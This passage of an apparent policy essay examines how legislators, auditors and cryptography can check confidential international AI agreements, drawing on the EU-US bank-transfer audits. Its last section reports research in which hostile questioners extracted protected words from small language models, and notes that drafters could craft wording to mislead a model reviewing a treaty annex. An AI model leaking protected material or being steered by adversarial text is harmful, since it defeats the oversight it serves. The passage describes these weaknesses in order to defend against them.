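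The clause should name readers by office, such as the members of a particular committee, its cleared engineers and the national audit office, because a list of individuals would go out of date at the next election. It should cover annexes, side letters, later amendments and the information the parties exchange under the agreement. Otherwise an overseer might be allowed to read the rule on declaring data centres but not the declarations. The clause should also let readers from the same state discuss the text with one another.

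Born and Leigh, whom the Agency for Fundamental Rights quotes, recommended in 2012 that overseers of intelligence services receive a copy of every cooperation agreement when the services make or revise it, and carry out random audits where possible. A United Nations set of good practices, reproduced in the agency's *Surveillance by intelligence services*, also provides for independent overseers to examine such arrangements. However, the agency reported that very few EU countries provided for outside review of these agreements, naming Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands among those that did.

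State B would probably want the same right for its own overseers, which would increase the number of people who could leak State A's secrets. If State B has no independent legislature, it might name a party body or a security ministry instead. State A would then have to decide whether access for its own legislators was worth giving that body its site list. It could limit the risk by letting each side's overseers see the full agreement but only summaries of the other side's most sensitive data.

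Negotiators who cannot agree on such a clause could settle for consent in advance. State B might mark each document it supplies as open or closed to State A's overseers, or agree that they may read a document unless State B objects within, say, 30 days. Under the second arrangement, State B could no longer block access by not answering a request. It could still object to everything, so the agreement should require written reasons for each objection. Even without such terms, the German court noted, originator control does not forbid disclosure absolutely, and a government that receives secret information must make all reasonable efforts to obtain consent.

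### Overseers who work together

Each state's overseers see their own government's files. If both groups did their work well and could talk to each other, they could together examine both sides of the agreement without either government opening its files to foreigners. They could also find out whether they had been shown the same text.

Five intelligence oversight bodies, from Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland, tried a modest version of this. Each investigated how its own country's services exchanged data on people who had gone abroad to fight for terrorist groups. They ran the inquiries at about the same time and met regularly to compare methods, laws and conclusions, but they did not exchange classified information. They described the results in *Strengthening oversight of international data exchange between intelligence and security services* (2018).

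During the project, secrecy rules repeatedly prevented the overseers from discussing matters they all knew about, such as the content of agreements between their services. Some facts were public in one country and confidential in another. None of the five bodies had an explicit legal basis for exchanging data with a foreign overseer. When services exchanged data, each body could examine only its own service's part, either how it collected and sent the data or how it received and used it.

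The five bodies proposed that overseers at least be able to discuss specific agreements between the services they oversee. As a further step, overseers could share information that the services had already shared. The case for this is strong because both governments already have the information, and the overseers on each side may already have read it. National laws would have to permit the discussion, and a clause in the agreement could remove any doubt about the partner's consent. Britain's commissioner for investigatory powers, Lord Justice Fulford, welcomed the five bodies' statement, and his office offered to share its experience, according to IPCO's *Strengthening oversight* (2018).

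If the legislatures of State A and State B had such permission, their engineers could meet and compare their copies of the annex line by line. They would quickly discover whether State A's overseer had received an outdated draft without the forty-first site. If both copies listed only 40 sites, State B's overseer could ask its own government why the new site was missing.

This works only if both overseers can act independently of their governments. The five bodies warned that their cooperation was only as strong as its weakest link, even though they came from European democracies with established oversight of intelligence. An American committee would have much less reason to rely on an assurance from a Chinese body that answered to the same leadership as the officials who negotiated the agreement.

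## Auditors who report without quoting

An overseer who relies on someone else's assurance needs to know what that person checked and how. An audit is meant to provide this information. The auditor sets out criteria, gathers evidence and publishes a conclusion for people who cannot see the evidence. A legislator who leaves a secure reading room satisfied may be right, but nobody outside can tell what the legislator looked for or how thoroughly.

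Auditors usually judge whether a government has kept an agreement by checking its conduct against the agreement's terms. If those terms are secret, the auditors cannot quote them in a public report. In the invented agreement, the public text requires State A and State B to declare every large data centre, but the confidential annex defines "large". An auditor who reported that State A had declared every large site would need to add that the annex defines the word, because readers would otherwise assume their own definition.

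### How sure the auditor is

To give reasonable assurance, meaning high but not absolute confidence, the auditor tests the evidence thoroughly enough to state an opinion outright. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, mostly asking questions and looking for inconsistent figures, and reports only whether they found signs of a problem. Under agreed-upon procedures, the auditor runs checks agreed with the client and reports the results without drawing a conclusion.

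Suppose that State A's national audit office examines the 22 sites that State A has declared. It could publish one of these sentences.

| Type of work | What the auditor could publish |
|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | "In our opinion, State A had declared every data centre that the agreement required it to declare on 31 December." |
| Limited assurance | "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that State A had left out a data centre it had to declare." |
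| Agreed-upon procedures | "We compared the declaration with the grid operator's records and found in it every data centre above the annex's power threshold." |

The limited-assurance sentence would be weak evidence if the auditor had only questioned the industry ministry and read its files, yet a minister could easily present it as proof that nothing was missing. With agreed-upon procedures, readers have to judge whether the checks were good enough, which is hard when they do not know the threshold. With reasonable assurance, they trust the auditor's judgement instead, so it suits a confidential agreement better, but it costs more.

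Sampling saves an auditor few visits when the list of sites is short. If State A has understated the power use of one of its 22 sites, an auditor who visits five at random has only a 23 per cent chance of visiting that one. The auditor would have to visit 21 to raise the chance to 95 per cent. Visits to declared sites would not reveal an undeclared one, so the auditor would still need the grid records.

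All three sentences cover only State A. Its audit office has no right to enter data centres in State B, so it could report only on what State A's government had done to check State B's declaration.

### What auditors may see

Section 716 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code gives GAO a right to federal agencies' records. If an agency withholds a record, the head of GAO can demand it in writing, report the refusal to Congress and eventually sue. But GAO cannot sue over records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

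Under Intelligence Community Directive 114, issued in 2011, the intelligence agencies must cooperate with GAO and may not issue blanket refusals to share information. But they generally withhold material for reviews of core intelligence work, such as collection and analysis. GAO could therefore probably audit an AI testing arrangement that the Commerce Department ran with a foreign partner. If the National Security Agency ran the same tests, it might call them core work and answer only to the congressional intelligence committees. Auditors may also choose to leave out classified agreements, as GAO did in its June 2026 audit.

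Britain's National Audit Office has a right to documents that government departments hold, but the National Audit Act 1983 bars it from questioning the merits of their policy objectives. The Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of parliamentarians, oversees the intelligence agencies. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, ministers can withhold sensitive information from the committee on national security grounds. The Act counts information from a foreign government as sensitive if that government does not consent to its disclosure, so a foreign partner's objection can help keep it from the committee.

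The EU treaties entitle the European Court of Auditors to any document it needs for its work. Europol (2011), the EU's police agency, listed the court among the bodies that provide assurance about Europol. But the court mainly audits the EU's finances, so it would have little to examine in a promise that costs almost nothing to keep.

### The agreement on bank transfers

European auditors have repeatedly inspected one confidential arrangement with the United States since 2010. Under the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program, the US Treasury searches records of international bank transfers for links to terrorism. Many of the records come from SWIFT, a company based in Belgium that carries payment messages between banks. The agreement between the EU and the United States on transferring this data took effect on 1 August 2010 and is public, but the Treasury's requests for data are secret.

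The Treasury sends SWIFT a request about once a month, listing the countries, period and types of message it wants. Europol receives a copy, along with documents explaining why the Treasury needs the data. A small Europol unit then checks that the request is clear, necessary and as narrow as possible, and that it does not seek data on payments within the Single Euro Payments Area. If Europol approves, SWIFT sends the data straight to the Treasury, and Europol never sees it.

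The Joint Supervisory Body, made up of experts from the member states' data protection authorities, checked how Europol handled personal data. It could demand any document Europol held and enter the premises at any time, according to its *Fifth Activity Report of the Joint Supervisory Body of Europol* (2013). Its inspectors visited Europol on 11 November 2010. Six days earlier, after a leak, the American authorities had asked Europol to treat the requests as Secret instead of Restricted. Europol maintained that the change did not affect the inspectors' access, but it did limit what they could publish.

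Isabel Cruz, who chaired the body, presented its findings to a committee of the European Parliament on 16 March 2011. The first four requests were almost identical and described the data too broadly and abstractly for Europol to have verified the requests properly. According to the European Parliament's *SWIFT implementation report* (2011), American officials had also told certain Europol staff things that persuaded them to approve the transfers, but the inspectors could not find out what. The inspectors had a right to every document, but none recorded what the officials had said. EDRi's *SWIFT agreement implementation not respecting data protection safeguards* adds that the inspectors considered a proper audit of whether the transfers were necessary "impossible", yet Europol had approved every request.

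Europol replied that the agreement allowed requests to be fairly abstract, because the Treasury had to show a link to terrorism only when it searched the data for a particular target. Europol had received eight requests by then and approved them all, but it had asked for more written information on five and spent 16 days on one that was due in 48 hours. This suggests that officials took some care, but not that they made the right decisions. Europol also argued that deciding what data was necessary called for police judgement, a point on which the inspectors had disagreed. It accepted all five of their recommendations and agreed that it should judge requests on written material that auditors could check.

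The day after Cruz spoke, the European Commission published a much more favourable review. Its team, which had worked with American officials, was satisfied that procedures were in place to keep the requests narrow "in principle". Both findings could be true, because sound procedures can be in place before anyone has shown that they lead to sound decisions.

### What later inspectors found

The supervisory body inspected Europol again in November 2011, November 2012 and May 2015. After the second inspection it published only a short statement. Statewatch's *EU-USA* quotes a passage noting that the United States had released no information on how much data it received.

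The supporting documents the auditors had to read grew from 51 pages in August 2010 to 104 in September 2012, according to the European Commission's *Report on the second joint review of the implementation of the Agreement* (2012). In their fourth inspection, the auditors examined every request since November 2012 and compared them with some older ones. They found that the clear improvements in relevance, accuracy and readability seen in 2012 had lasted, and they considered Europol's procedures sufficient. They also noted in the Europol Joint Supervisory Body's *Europol JSB Inspection of the Implementation of the TFTP Agreement* (2015) that some of the information used to justify requests was out of date.

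The inspectors also repeated a wider concern that, however carefully Europol narrowed each request, the programme still involved massive, regular transfers of Europeans' data. They could point this out, but their job was to check Europol's work, not to decide whether the EU should have made the agreement.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, took over supervision of Europol in May 2017, according to the *Sixth Activity Report of the Joint Supervisory Body of Europol* (2017). In February 2019, EDPS inspectors read the US Treasury's six most recent requests and interviewed the officials who handled them. They concluded that Europol managed the work well overall but relied on some American claims it could not check. For example, the Treasury justified its requests with an annual review of which countries and types of message were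 most useful, but Europol never saw that review.

The EDPS (2019) also found that nobody checked whether SWIFT and Europol had received the same request. If the Treasury sent SWIFT a longer list of countries, by mistake or on purpose, Europol would approve one request and SWIFT would answer another. This failure of authenticity was still possible almost nine years after the transfers began. Auditors of an AI agreement could easily make the same omission if they checked the test results a developer sent to one government but not what it sent to the other.

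### The report the Ombudsman could not read

In August 2012, Europol refused to publish the full report of the second inspection. A member of the European Parliament complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. Emily O'Reilly, who held the post when the case closed, had a legal right to inspect the report to judge whether Europol had good reason to withhold it. Europol cooperated and arranged the necessary security.

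But Europol first had to ask the Americans. The Commission and the United States had agreed on "technical modalities", a document setting out how Europol would verify the requests. One clause barred Europol from sharing any information from the Treasury unless the Treasury agreed in writing. The document was a side agreement that, according to the European Ombudsman, neither the Council nor the Parliament had approved. A European watchdog had written the inspection report about a European agency, but the report drew on American information, and the Treasury claimed control over who could read it.

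The American authorities refused. They complained that the Joint Supervisory Body had written a classified report without their knowledge and then released a public summary without permission. They feared that sharing more would damage trust. O'Reilly promised that she and her staff would keep the contents confidential, as the law required, and appealed to the American ambassador, but the authorities still refused. She closed the inquiry on 2 September 2014.

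Sophie in 't Veld, the Dutch member who had sued over the Council's legal opinion, told EUobserver that the report contained no intelligence or operational information. Her claim is hard to assess because the supervisory body had given the Parliament only a summary. O'Reilly (2015) could not settle the matter either, and in *My decision in case 1148/2013/TN against the European Police Office (Europol)* she reminded the Commission that she had reached no conclusion on the substance of the complaint.

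She could still tell the public who had stopped her and under what clause. She thought the modalities might well be legally valid, but said the way the Commission had adopted them was a sign of a "democratic deficit". She suggested that future agreements of this kind include a specific provision for scrutiny by EU oversight bodies. In an AI agreement, that provision would need to cover auditors' reports as well as the text and data. Otherwise the partner could let an auditor in and then stop anyone else from reading the report.

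### Clearing a report for release

An auditor who has used secret evidence can write a public report and put the sensitive findings in a classified annex. Typically the audited body comments on a draft, and whoever controls the secret information marks the passages that can't be published. The auditor then rewords or removes them, publishes the report and sends the annex only to readers with clearance. In the first bank-transfer inspection, Europol received the draft on 8 February 2011 and commented ten days later. It received the final report on 4 March and the annex two weeks after that.

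For the Commission's 2012 review, the reviewers signed non-disclosure agreements backed by legal penalties and could read some documents only on the Treasury's premises. Before publication, the Commission let the Treasury check the report for classified or sensitive information.

Such a check can protect real secrets, but it also gives the audited body some choice over what the public learns. The Treasury disclosed that the volume of data it received was falling, and the Commission's report included examples of terrorist cases in which the programme had helped. But the Treasury would not disclose the volume itself, which had been central to the debate, arguing that the figure could help terrorists work out which types of message to avoid.

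Vague wording can mislead as much as an omission. Suppose an auditor finds that the power meters at three of State A's 22 sites do not work, so nobody knows whether the figures declared for those sites are right. During clearance, that finding might be reworded as "Measuring arrangements at some sites could be improved." This would still be true, but few readers would realise that the figures for more than a tenth of the sites were unreliable.

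Auditors can at least show where something is missing. The EDPS listed eight findings in its 2019 report and blacked out the text of the eighth, so readers knew that it was classified but not how serious it was. In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee must state in its reports to Parliament whether the prime minister has had anything removed. An auditor could go further and say whether the withheld findings would change the published conclusion. Such a statement would rarely reveal a secret, and careful readers would notice if it was missing.

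Publication can also be slow. The EDPS dated its report 28 May 2019, but it was not published until 14 November (EDPS 2019). It is unclear how much of the delay was due to clearance, but at one request a month, Europol would have handled about five more requests in that time.

Full reports of this kind are unusual. The EDPS does not normally publish its audit reports but summarises them from time to time, according to its *2025 Europol Inspection*. Its *Executive Summary of the Europol inspection report* (2026), for example, is a redacted account of an inspection that covered Europol's data exchanges with private parties. A summary is easier to clear for publication, but readers cannot see how much evidence supports each conclusion.

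### Dependence on the audited body

Critics can fairly object that an auditor sees only what the audited body provides. In 2019, the EDPS inspectors asked for the risk assessment behind Europol's link with SWIFT and did not get it. The Commission was "broadly" satisfied with the bank-transfer agreement in its sixth joint review, which covered 2019 to 2021. But Agence Europe's *Terrorist Finance Tracking, Commission “broadly” satisfied with EU-US agreement* notes that the Commission based this view on information from the Treasury or Europol.

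A legal right of access helps, but it did not help O'Reilly. When auditors cannot get access, their main recourse is to report this publicly. They call the missing evidence a scope limitation, and if it is serious enough they decline to give an opinion. The supervisory body did something similar in 2011 when it reported that nobody could verify the requests. The report revealed no secrets, but the Parliament's rapporteur on the agreement said that members felt betrayed, and the Treasury afterwards put more information in writing. The European Commission attributed much of the added information to Europol's requests and the supervisory body's recommendations.

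A government is less likely to respond to an auditor's refusal to give an opinion if it does not fear embarrassment, or if a loyal majority in parliament protects it. Legislators then need to attach a consequence to the refusal. For example, they could release next year's money for a joint AI testing programme only after the auditor has given an opinion.

An auditor can also become too friendly with the people it inspects. The supervisory body advised Europol on new procedures, held workshops with its staff and then inspected the results. Between 2012 and 2017 it never used its power to take an unresolved complaint to Europol's management board. Cooperation may have made this unnecessary, since the requests did improve. But an outsider cannot easily tell whether an auditor has nothing to complain about or is reluctant to complain. The German opposition had similar doubts about Graulich, the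 expert the government had proposed.

### Good files and bad decisions

An audit of procedure can miss a bad decision if officials have documented it well. From February 2011 to September 2012, Europol approved all 21 requests it received. The Commission's reviewers looked at two sets of supporting documents and concluded that the process had reached an "entirely satisfactory" level. They didn't think it was their job to replace Europol's decision with their own less informed judgement.

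Europol may have scrutinized the requests even though it approved all 21. The technical modalities required it to consult the Treasury before refusing a request, so the two sides may have settled their disagreements first. But if no reviewer will reconsider the decisions themselves, an agency could approve every request and still pass each audit by keeping its records in order.

Auditors can deal with this by repeating some of the work. They could give a second team the documents behind ten past requests, without revealing the outcomes, and report how often the two teams disagreed. For an AI agreement, they could rerun State A's tests on a few models and compare the scores. They could publish the rate of disagreement without identifying a model or quoting a test question.

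Even a perfect match would not show that the tests were effective. If the annex used the weak 50-question test described earlier, an auditor could truthfully report that State A had tested every model as required, and readers would wrongly conclude that dangerous models had been caught. The auditor should therefore also assess whether the test can do what is promised in the public text. If explaining the weakness would help a developer exploit it, the auditor could put the details in the classified annex and state in the public report that a pass gives little assurance of safety. Legislators should decide whether the agreement is still worth having.

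### Borrowing AI expertise

Few auditors could run such tests without help. The Joint Supervisory Body dealt with a similar problem by picking each inspection team for the legal and technical skills the job required, and by borrowing experts from national data protection authorities. An audit office could borrow engineers from a government AI testing institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These engineers already know how to test frontier models, and some may have the necessary clearance.

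But the same institute may have written the annex, run its tests or made its own agreement with the foreign partner, in which case its engineers would be judging their colleagues' work. They might also hesitate to criticise a developer whose cooperation the institute needs for future tests. Even if they were fair, an outsider would have good reason to doubt their verdict.

The audit office could use engineers who had not worked on the agreement and would not join the team responsible for it until, say, two years after the audit. That would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it, because the engineers and that team would still have the same director. If the institute's own agreement is being audited, its staff should explain the tests and answer the auditors' questions, and engineers from elsewhere should judge whether the answers are right.

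Those engineers could come from universities, the audit office's own small technical staff, or an institute in a third country, State C. State C would have less reason to protect either party, but it would learn some of both parties' secrets, and State B could veto its involvement under originator control. State A would therefore need State B's consent to using State C's engineers before signing the agreement.

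## Proving facts about a text without showing it

State A would need State B's consent less often if overseers could check facts about the agreement without seeing more of it. Cryptography allows some of these checks. Two governments can publish a short code that commits them to the exact wording of a secret text, and later prove to an outsider that a particular clause or number comes from that text.

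### A code for the exact wording

A hash function is a public calculation that turns a file of any length into a code of fixed length. SHA-256, one of the most common, produces a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 letters and digits. For example, it turns "abc" into a code that begins ba7816bf. Anyone who repeats the calculation on the same file gets the same code, but changing one comma in a 200-page treaty gives a completely different one.

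Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If a government publishes the hash of a text today and releases the text in ten years, anyone can hash the released text and see whether officials changed a word. However, a plain hash may not keep the text hidden. A cryptographic commitment is a published code that lets people detect changes in the same way and also hides the text.

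Suppose the annex contains the clause "Either party may suspend testing on 30 days' notice", and State A publishes a plain hash of that clause. A journalist who guesses the wording but not the number can hash the sentence with every number from 1 to 365 and see which result matches the published hash. An ordinary laptop can compute more than a million hashes a second, so the search would take less than a thousandth of a second. Hashing the whole annex would help only a little, because someone with a leaked late draft might be missing just one or two numbers.

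To prevent this, officials can add a long random value to the text before they hash it. Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, added 256 random bits in a prototype for tracking secret court orders. The journalist would then have to guess both the clause and the random value, which has about 10⁷⁷ possibilities. Officials store the random value with the text and show it only to people entitled to check the text.

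This protects the text against any foreseeable computer. For national security secrets, Frankle and colleagues point to schemes whose codes reveal nothing even to an opponent with unlimited computing power. But such an opponent could pass off a different text as the original, because no scheme can absolutely guarantee both that the text stays secret and that it can't be swapped for another.

### Signing day

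On signing day, officials from State A and State B agree on one final file that contains the main text and the annex in both languages. They choose a random value, and each side computes the code on its own computer. If the results match, both governments publish the code that day.

An overseer in State A can then take the 64 characters into the reading room on a slip of paper. The room holds the file, the random value and a computer with no network connection. If the computer produces the same code from the file and the random value, the file is the one that State B endorsed on signing day. The outdated draft without the forty-first site would give a different code, so the overseer would detect it without seeing State B's copy.

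Both governments need to publish a code. If only State A did so, its officials could publish the code of the outdated draft and show the overseer that draft, and the two would match. If both governments publish codes, the deception works only if State B joins it.

The overseer also has to trust the computer. A machine supplied by the ministry could display the expected code for any file, so the legislature's own engineers should supply the machine and leave it in the room. The overseer should read the file on that machine, because a printout might differ from the file.

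All 64 characters of the code have to match. If an overseer compared only the first eight, a forger could keep changing the spacing in a false text until those eight matched. That would take about four billion attempts, or a little over an hour at a million a second. There will also be false alarms, because saving a document again can change hidden data in the file and therefore the code.

Overseers in different countries could compare hash codes even if they could not discuss the text. The five European oversight bodies that examined data exchanges could not talk about agreements that they all knew. They could have checked whether they had the same document by reading 64 characters over the telephone, although a cautious ministry might classify even the code. SWIFT and Europol could likewise each hash the American request and check that they had received the same one, which would deal with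 the gap that European inspectors found in the bank-transfer programme.

If the agreement's existence is secret, the governments can lodge the code with a committee instead of publishing it. They should also plan to replace the hash function. Researchers have made two different files with the same code under SHA-1, an older function, so parties to a 30-year agreement may need to publish a new code before SHA-256 becomes unsafe.

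### Showing one clause out of 64

A single code for the whole text is useful only to someone who may see the whole text. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, lets a government show one clause and prove that it belongs to the text.

Suppose the annex has 64 clauses. Officials add a separate random value to each clause and hash the two together, which gives 64 codes. They join neighbouring codes in pairs and hash each pair, leaving 32. They repeat this until one code remains, called the root. Both governments publish the root.

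To prove that clause 23 is genuine, State A shows the clause, its random value and six hashes. The person checking hashes the clause with its random value, joins the result to the hash of clause 24 and hashes the pair. They repeat this step with the hashes covering clauses 21–22, 17–20, 25–32, 1–16 and 33–64, in that order. If the final result matches the published root, clause 23 belongs to the annex. At 32 bytes each, the six hashes take up 192 bytes, and an annex with a thousand clauses would need only ten hashes.

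The other 63 clauses stay hidden as long as each has its own random value. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, use the same structure so that one signature covers answers to many people, and each person can check their own answer without learning anyone else's.

If both governments sign the root, State A can black out any clause by replacing it with its code, and the signatures will still be valid for the rest. Cryptographers call this a redactable signature. An ordinary digital signature on the whole file would fail if anyone removed a word.

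An engineer without clearance for the site list could use this to study the definition of "large" and confirm that it was the real one. State A could also show its legislators the full entries for its own 22 sites and only codes for the 18 that State B controls. The legislators could count 40 entries and check that their 22 were genuine. If they asked about the forty-first site, State B could not add it to the list afterwards without changing the root.

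A government can still mislead people with a genuine clause. A minister might prove that clause 23 requires tests of every model without mentioning clause 41, which lets either state postpone them indefinitely. Someone who has read the whole annex should therefore confirm that no hidden clause changes the meaning of the disclosed one.

### Proving a statement about a hidden number

When even one clause is too sensitive to show, a zero-knowledge proof can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a classic example, a prover knows how to colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour, and wants to convince a verifier of this without showing the colouring.

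The prover swaps the colours at random, so that every red country might become blue, for example, and publishes a cryptographic commitment to each country's colour. The verifier picks one border. The prover reveals the colours on either side of it, and the verifier checks that they differ. Because of the random swap, the verifier learns nothing else about the original colouring. They then repeat the process with a new swap.

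If the map has 100 borders and the colouring is wrong at one of them, the verifier has a 1 per cent chance of catching the prover in each round. After 1,000 rounds, a cheating prover has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of escaping detection. Mathematicians can translate any statement that a computer could quickly check, given the secret evidence, into a colouring problem like this one. Modern methods replace the rounds with a single short file that anyone can check.

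Suppose a law in State A requires any agreement on AI data centres to cover every site above a power threshold, which the government may not set higher than 150 megawatts. The secret annex sets it at 100. The ministry writes a program that checks that the threshold clause leads to the published root and that the number in it is no higher than 150. The ministry then publishes a proof that the program would accept its secret clause. The public learns that the threshold complies with the law, but not what it is.

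Each proof reveals something about the text, and several proofs together can reveal an exact term. If the threshold is a whole number between 50 and 150, anyone who can ask whether it is above a given figure can find it with seven well-chosen questions. The two governments would therefore have to agree in advance on which facts State A may prove.

Ordinary legal prose is much harder to handle because the program needs a rule it can apply mechanically. It can compare 100 with 150, but it cannot decide whether a notice period is "reasonable" or whether two clauses conflict.

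| Statement about the annex | Could a zero-knowledge proof show it? |
|---|---|
| The power threshold is no higher than 150 megawatts | Yes, if the number has a fixed place in the text |
| The annex lists exactly 40 sites | Yes, if each site has its own entry |
| Neither state can stop testing on less than 90 days' notice | Only for the notice clause, since another clause could override it |
| The tests would catch a dangerous model | No |

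Drafters could make more of the agreement provable by putting numbers, dates and site entries in a separate schedule with a fixed format. They would have to do this before signing. The main text would still need to define the numbers, for example by specifying whether the threshold refers to average or peak power.

### Court orders and secret laws

Frankle and colleagues designed their system for American courts that secretly order technology companies to hand over customers' data. Google alone received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement agencies in 2016. Judges often seal the orders temporarily and then forget to unseal them, so the public has little idea how much surveillance the courts allow.

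In the proposed system, a judge who signs an order also publishes a cryptographic commitment to it and the date its seal expires. When the police send the company a request, they publish a commitment to the request and a zero-knowledge proof that it matches the order, for example that both name the same email address. The company does the same for the data it hands over. Members of the public can check the proofs, and once the seal has expired they can ask for the order.

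State A could use a similar method when its industry ministry tells data centre operators which sites they must declare. The ministry could publish a code for its instructions and prove that they use the threshold in the agreement's annex. Outsiders would then know that the ministry had passed on the agreed figure, even though neither document was public.

The prototype was fast enough for this. Each proof was 287 bytes and took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to generate. Checking the simpler kinds took a few milliseconds. The police could also prove that a request matched one of 1,000 orders without revealing which, and checking that proof took about a third of a second. But the longest message tested was 1,232 bytes, or roughly 200 English words, and the work grew with the length. For a long agreement, it would make sense to prove facts about single clauses in a hash tree.

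The proofs also need a one-off set-up in which computers generate keys from random numbers. Anyone who learned those numbers could forge proofs. If several parties generate the keys together, the keys are safe as long as at least one party is honest and destroys its share of the numbers. If State A's legislature took part, it would not have to trust either government to do this.

The system can also produce totals without revealing the figures behind them. Each judge splits a figure, such as the number of orders issued against Google, into 12 random-looking parts that add up to it, and sends one part to each of 12 appeal courts. Together the courts can work out the national total, but no single court can recover a judge's figure. With data from 1,000 judges, the appeal courts' share of the work took less than 20 seconds. Intelligence agencies in several countries could use the method to publish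 their combined number of AI understandings, provided each agency counted honestly.

Goldwasser and Park's *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) covers a case even closer to a confidential agreement, because the rule itself is secret. Their proposal lets the public check that secret records obey a secret rule, and prevents officials from back-dating entries. State A could record how it tested each model and prove that every record met the annex's requirements, without publishing the records or the annex. Like an audit of compliance, the proof would not show whether the requirements were any good.

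Goldwasser and Park also describe a version in which an organisation must pay a fee if its secret records show a violation. That may work within one country, where a court can decide disputes. *Smart treaties* (2025) argues that states could hardly enforce treaties automatically and would still need a trusted third party to arbitrate.

### The letter that nobody hashed

Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot make people record what they did. If the police and a company both want to hide a request, they can publish nothing. In the American system, a judge might still notice the omission if the data turned up as evidence in a trial. Two governments with a secret side letter have no judge overseeing them, and the letter may never come up in court.

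A published code therefore cannot reveal an unregistered side agreement, so an overseer still needs the registers and signed nil returns described earlier. Hashing could even create false confidence, because a minister could truthfully announce that the legislature had verified the text cryptographically while the letter that lets State B stop testing remained undisclosed. If the understanding reached in Shenzhen was purely oral, there was no text to hash.

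If the codes matched, the overseer could rule out an outdated draft as the explanation for the forty-first data centre. It would also be unlikely that the annex was only a proposal, because State B would have had little reason to publish a code for a text it had not accepted. The overseer would still have to investigate the other explanations.

Cryptographic commitments could do more if State B also used them for its declarations. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes that a state commit at the start to a complete list of sensitive sites without revealing it. The state then opens the list in stages, while inspectors check each part. The paper applies the idea to the possible nuclear disarmament of North Korea, which might be reluctant to hand over a full list of its military sites before receiving anything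 in return.

State B could do the same with a list of its data centres, opening the list one region at a time. If inspectors found a large site missing from the list for a region already opened, State B could not claim to have declared it all along. The list would still prove nothing about uninspected regions.

The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, considers a state that limits its missiles without signing a treaty. The state could publish a cryptographically protected declaration and periodically show, under satellite observation, that some of its silos were empty. A public source of random numbers would help choose the silos, so the state could not simply pick the ones that suited it.

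This research consists of proposals, prototypes and hypothetical cases, and includes no example of a government using these methods for an international agreement. That is only weak evidence that no government has, since a code lodged privately with a committee would leave no public trace. Publishing a code takes a few minutes and free software, so cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Governments may be more worried that publishing one would confirm that a secret text exists, or prevent them from later claiming that the text was different.

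### An AI model as the reader

An AI model can handle legal prose that a zero-knowledge proof cannot. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) suggests using a model as a trusted go-between for parties that do not want to share their data with each other. The parties agree beforehand on the model, the exact question, the material it may receive and the answers it may give. The model must not retain the material afterwards.

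One of their examples is a regulator who wants to know whether a company stores customers' private data unsafely. The model examines the company's software and database but can output only "yes" or "no". State A's legislature and State B could similarly agree to ask the model whether any clause lets either party stop testing on less than 90 days' notice. The model would receive the whole annex, so it could consider clause 41 as well as the notice clause. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) describes a wider framework for this kind of selective disclosure, but cautions that such tools are not complete solutions on their own.

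Everyone involved needs to know which model ran and what it received. The current proposals rely on trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a computer that keep out other software, including the operating system. The hardware signs a hash of the program inside, together with a fresh random number from the person checking, so nobody can reuse an old signature. In Duddu and He's design, the signed record also covers the document, the question and the answer. An overseer could match the document against the code from signing day to confirm that the model received the real annex.

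Duddu and He built a prototype and tested it with three fairly small open models. In one test, the models had to answer questions about short documents without revealing certain words, such as names. When hostile questioners tried to extract those words, two of the unprotected models leaked them every time and the third did so in 57 per cent of its answers. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions and had another model check each answer and rewrite it if necessary. After this, 1 to 3 per cent of the answers revealed the protected words, directly or indirectly, and the answers were almost as accurate as before.

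A leak rate of 3 per cent is still too high if people can keep asking. If each attempt were independent, 100 attempts would have about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one leak. Restricting the model to answering "yes" or "no" to a short list of agreed questions is much safer, because each answer can reveal very little.

A typical answer took about 11 seconds, or 40 if the second model had to rewrite it. Using only cryptography would remove the need to trust the hardware, but Duddu and He cite one such system that takes about five minutes per token (roughly a word). *Conditional Recall* (2025), which studies negotiation through AI models inside protected hardware, also reports that the protection slows the chips by no more than 7 per cent but is not immune to attack.

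Rival governments would struggle to trust the same hardware. Duddu and He assume that everyone trusts the manufacturer, and their prototype uses chips from Intel and Nvidia. A Chinese ministry would be very unlikely to give a secret annex to a machine whose trustworthiness depended on an American company's signing key, and the US government would probably have the same objection to a Chinese chip. Shumailov and colleagues imagine a simpler machine that the parties could X-ray and compare with its blueprints, shield against radio signals, and switch off to erase its memory. They describe it as hypothetical, and the two governments might still disagree about what the X-rays showed.

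The model might also give the wrong answer. Shumailov and colleagues concede that their approach offers weaker guarantees than cryptography, partly because people cannot always turn a question in ordinary language into a precise calculation. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, to check three-colour solutions for a thousand random networks, and it was right only 35 per cent of the time. Models have improved greatly since then, but there is no reason to use one when a conventional program can give an exact answer. State A could prove its numbers with cryptography and use the model for questions about wording.

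Officials could also draft the annex to fool the model. The parties need an open model to check exactly what is running, but Shumailov and colleagues point out that people can then search offline for inputs that mislead it. Drafters who wanted to hide an escape clause could try hundreds of wordings until they found one the model missed. The legislature could make this harder by choosing the model after the governments had published their code for the text.

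A model would be easier to use inside the secure reading room. The legislature could put one on a computer with no network connection, for readers who are allowed to see the annex but may not bring an expert. The model could explain why the 50-question test is weak, or list every clause that affects the right to leave. Its answers would not need to be limited to "yes" or "no", because the computer would stay in the room. Legislators could also check its explanations against the text, which someone outside who received only a "yes" could not do.

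## Checking that a confidential commitment is kept

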